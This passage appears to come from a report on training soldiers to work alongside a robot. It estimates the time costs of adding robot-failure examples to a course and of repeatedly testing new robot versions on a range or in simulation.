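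Adding failures to a course can take little work. Johnson and colleagues made only small changes to 70 minutes of slides and practice. The 12-hour course would take 96 hours of soldiers' time for a class of eight, plus the instructors' time and the simulator. Keeping it accurate as the robot changes could take more work. Running the robot 20 times through each of five situations means 100 runs, or 25 hours on a training range at 15 minutes each. If the developers released a new version every month, testing would take 300 hours a year, so testers might have to do most of the runs in simulation and repeat only a few with the real robot.
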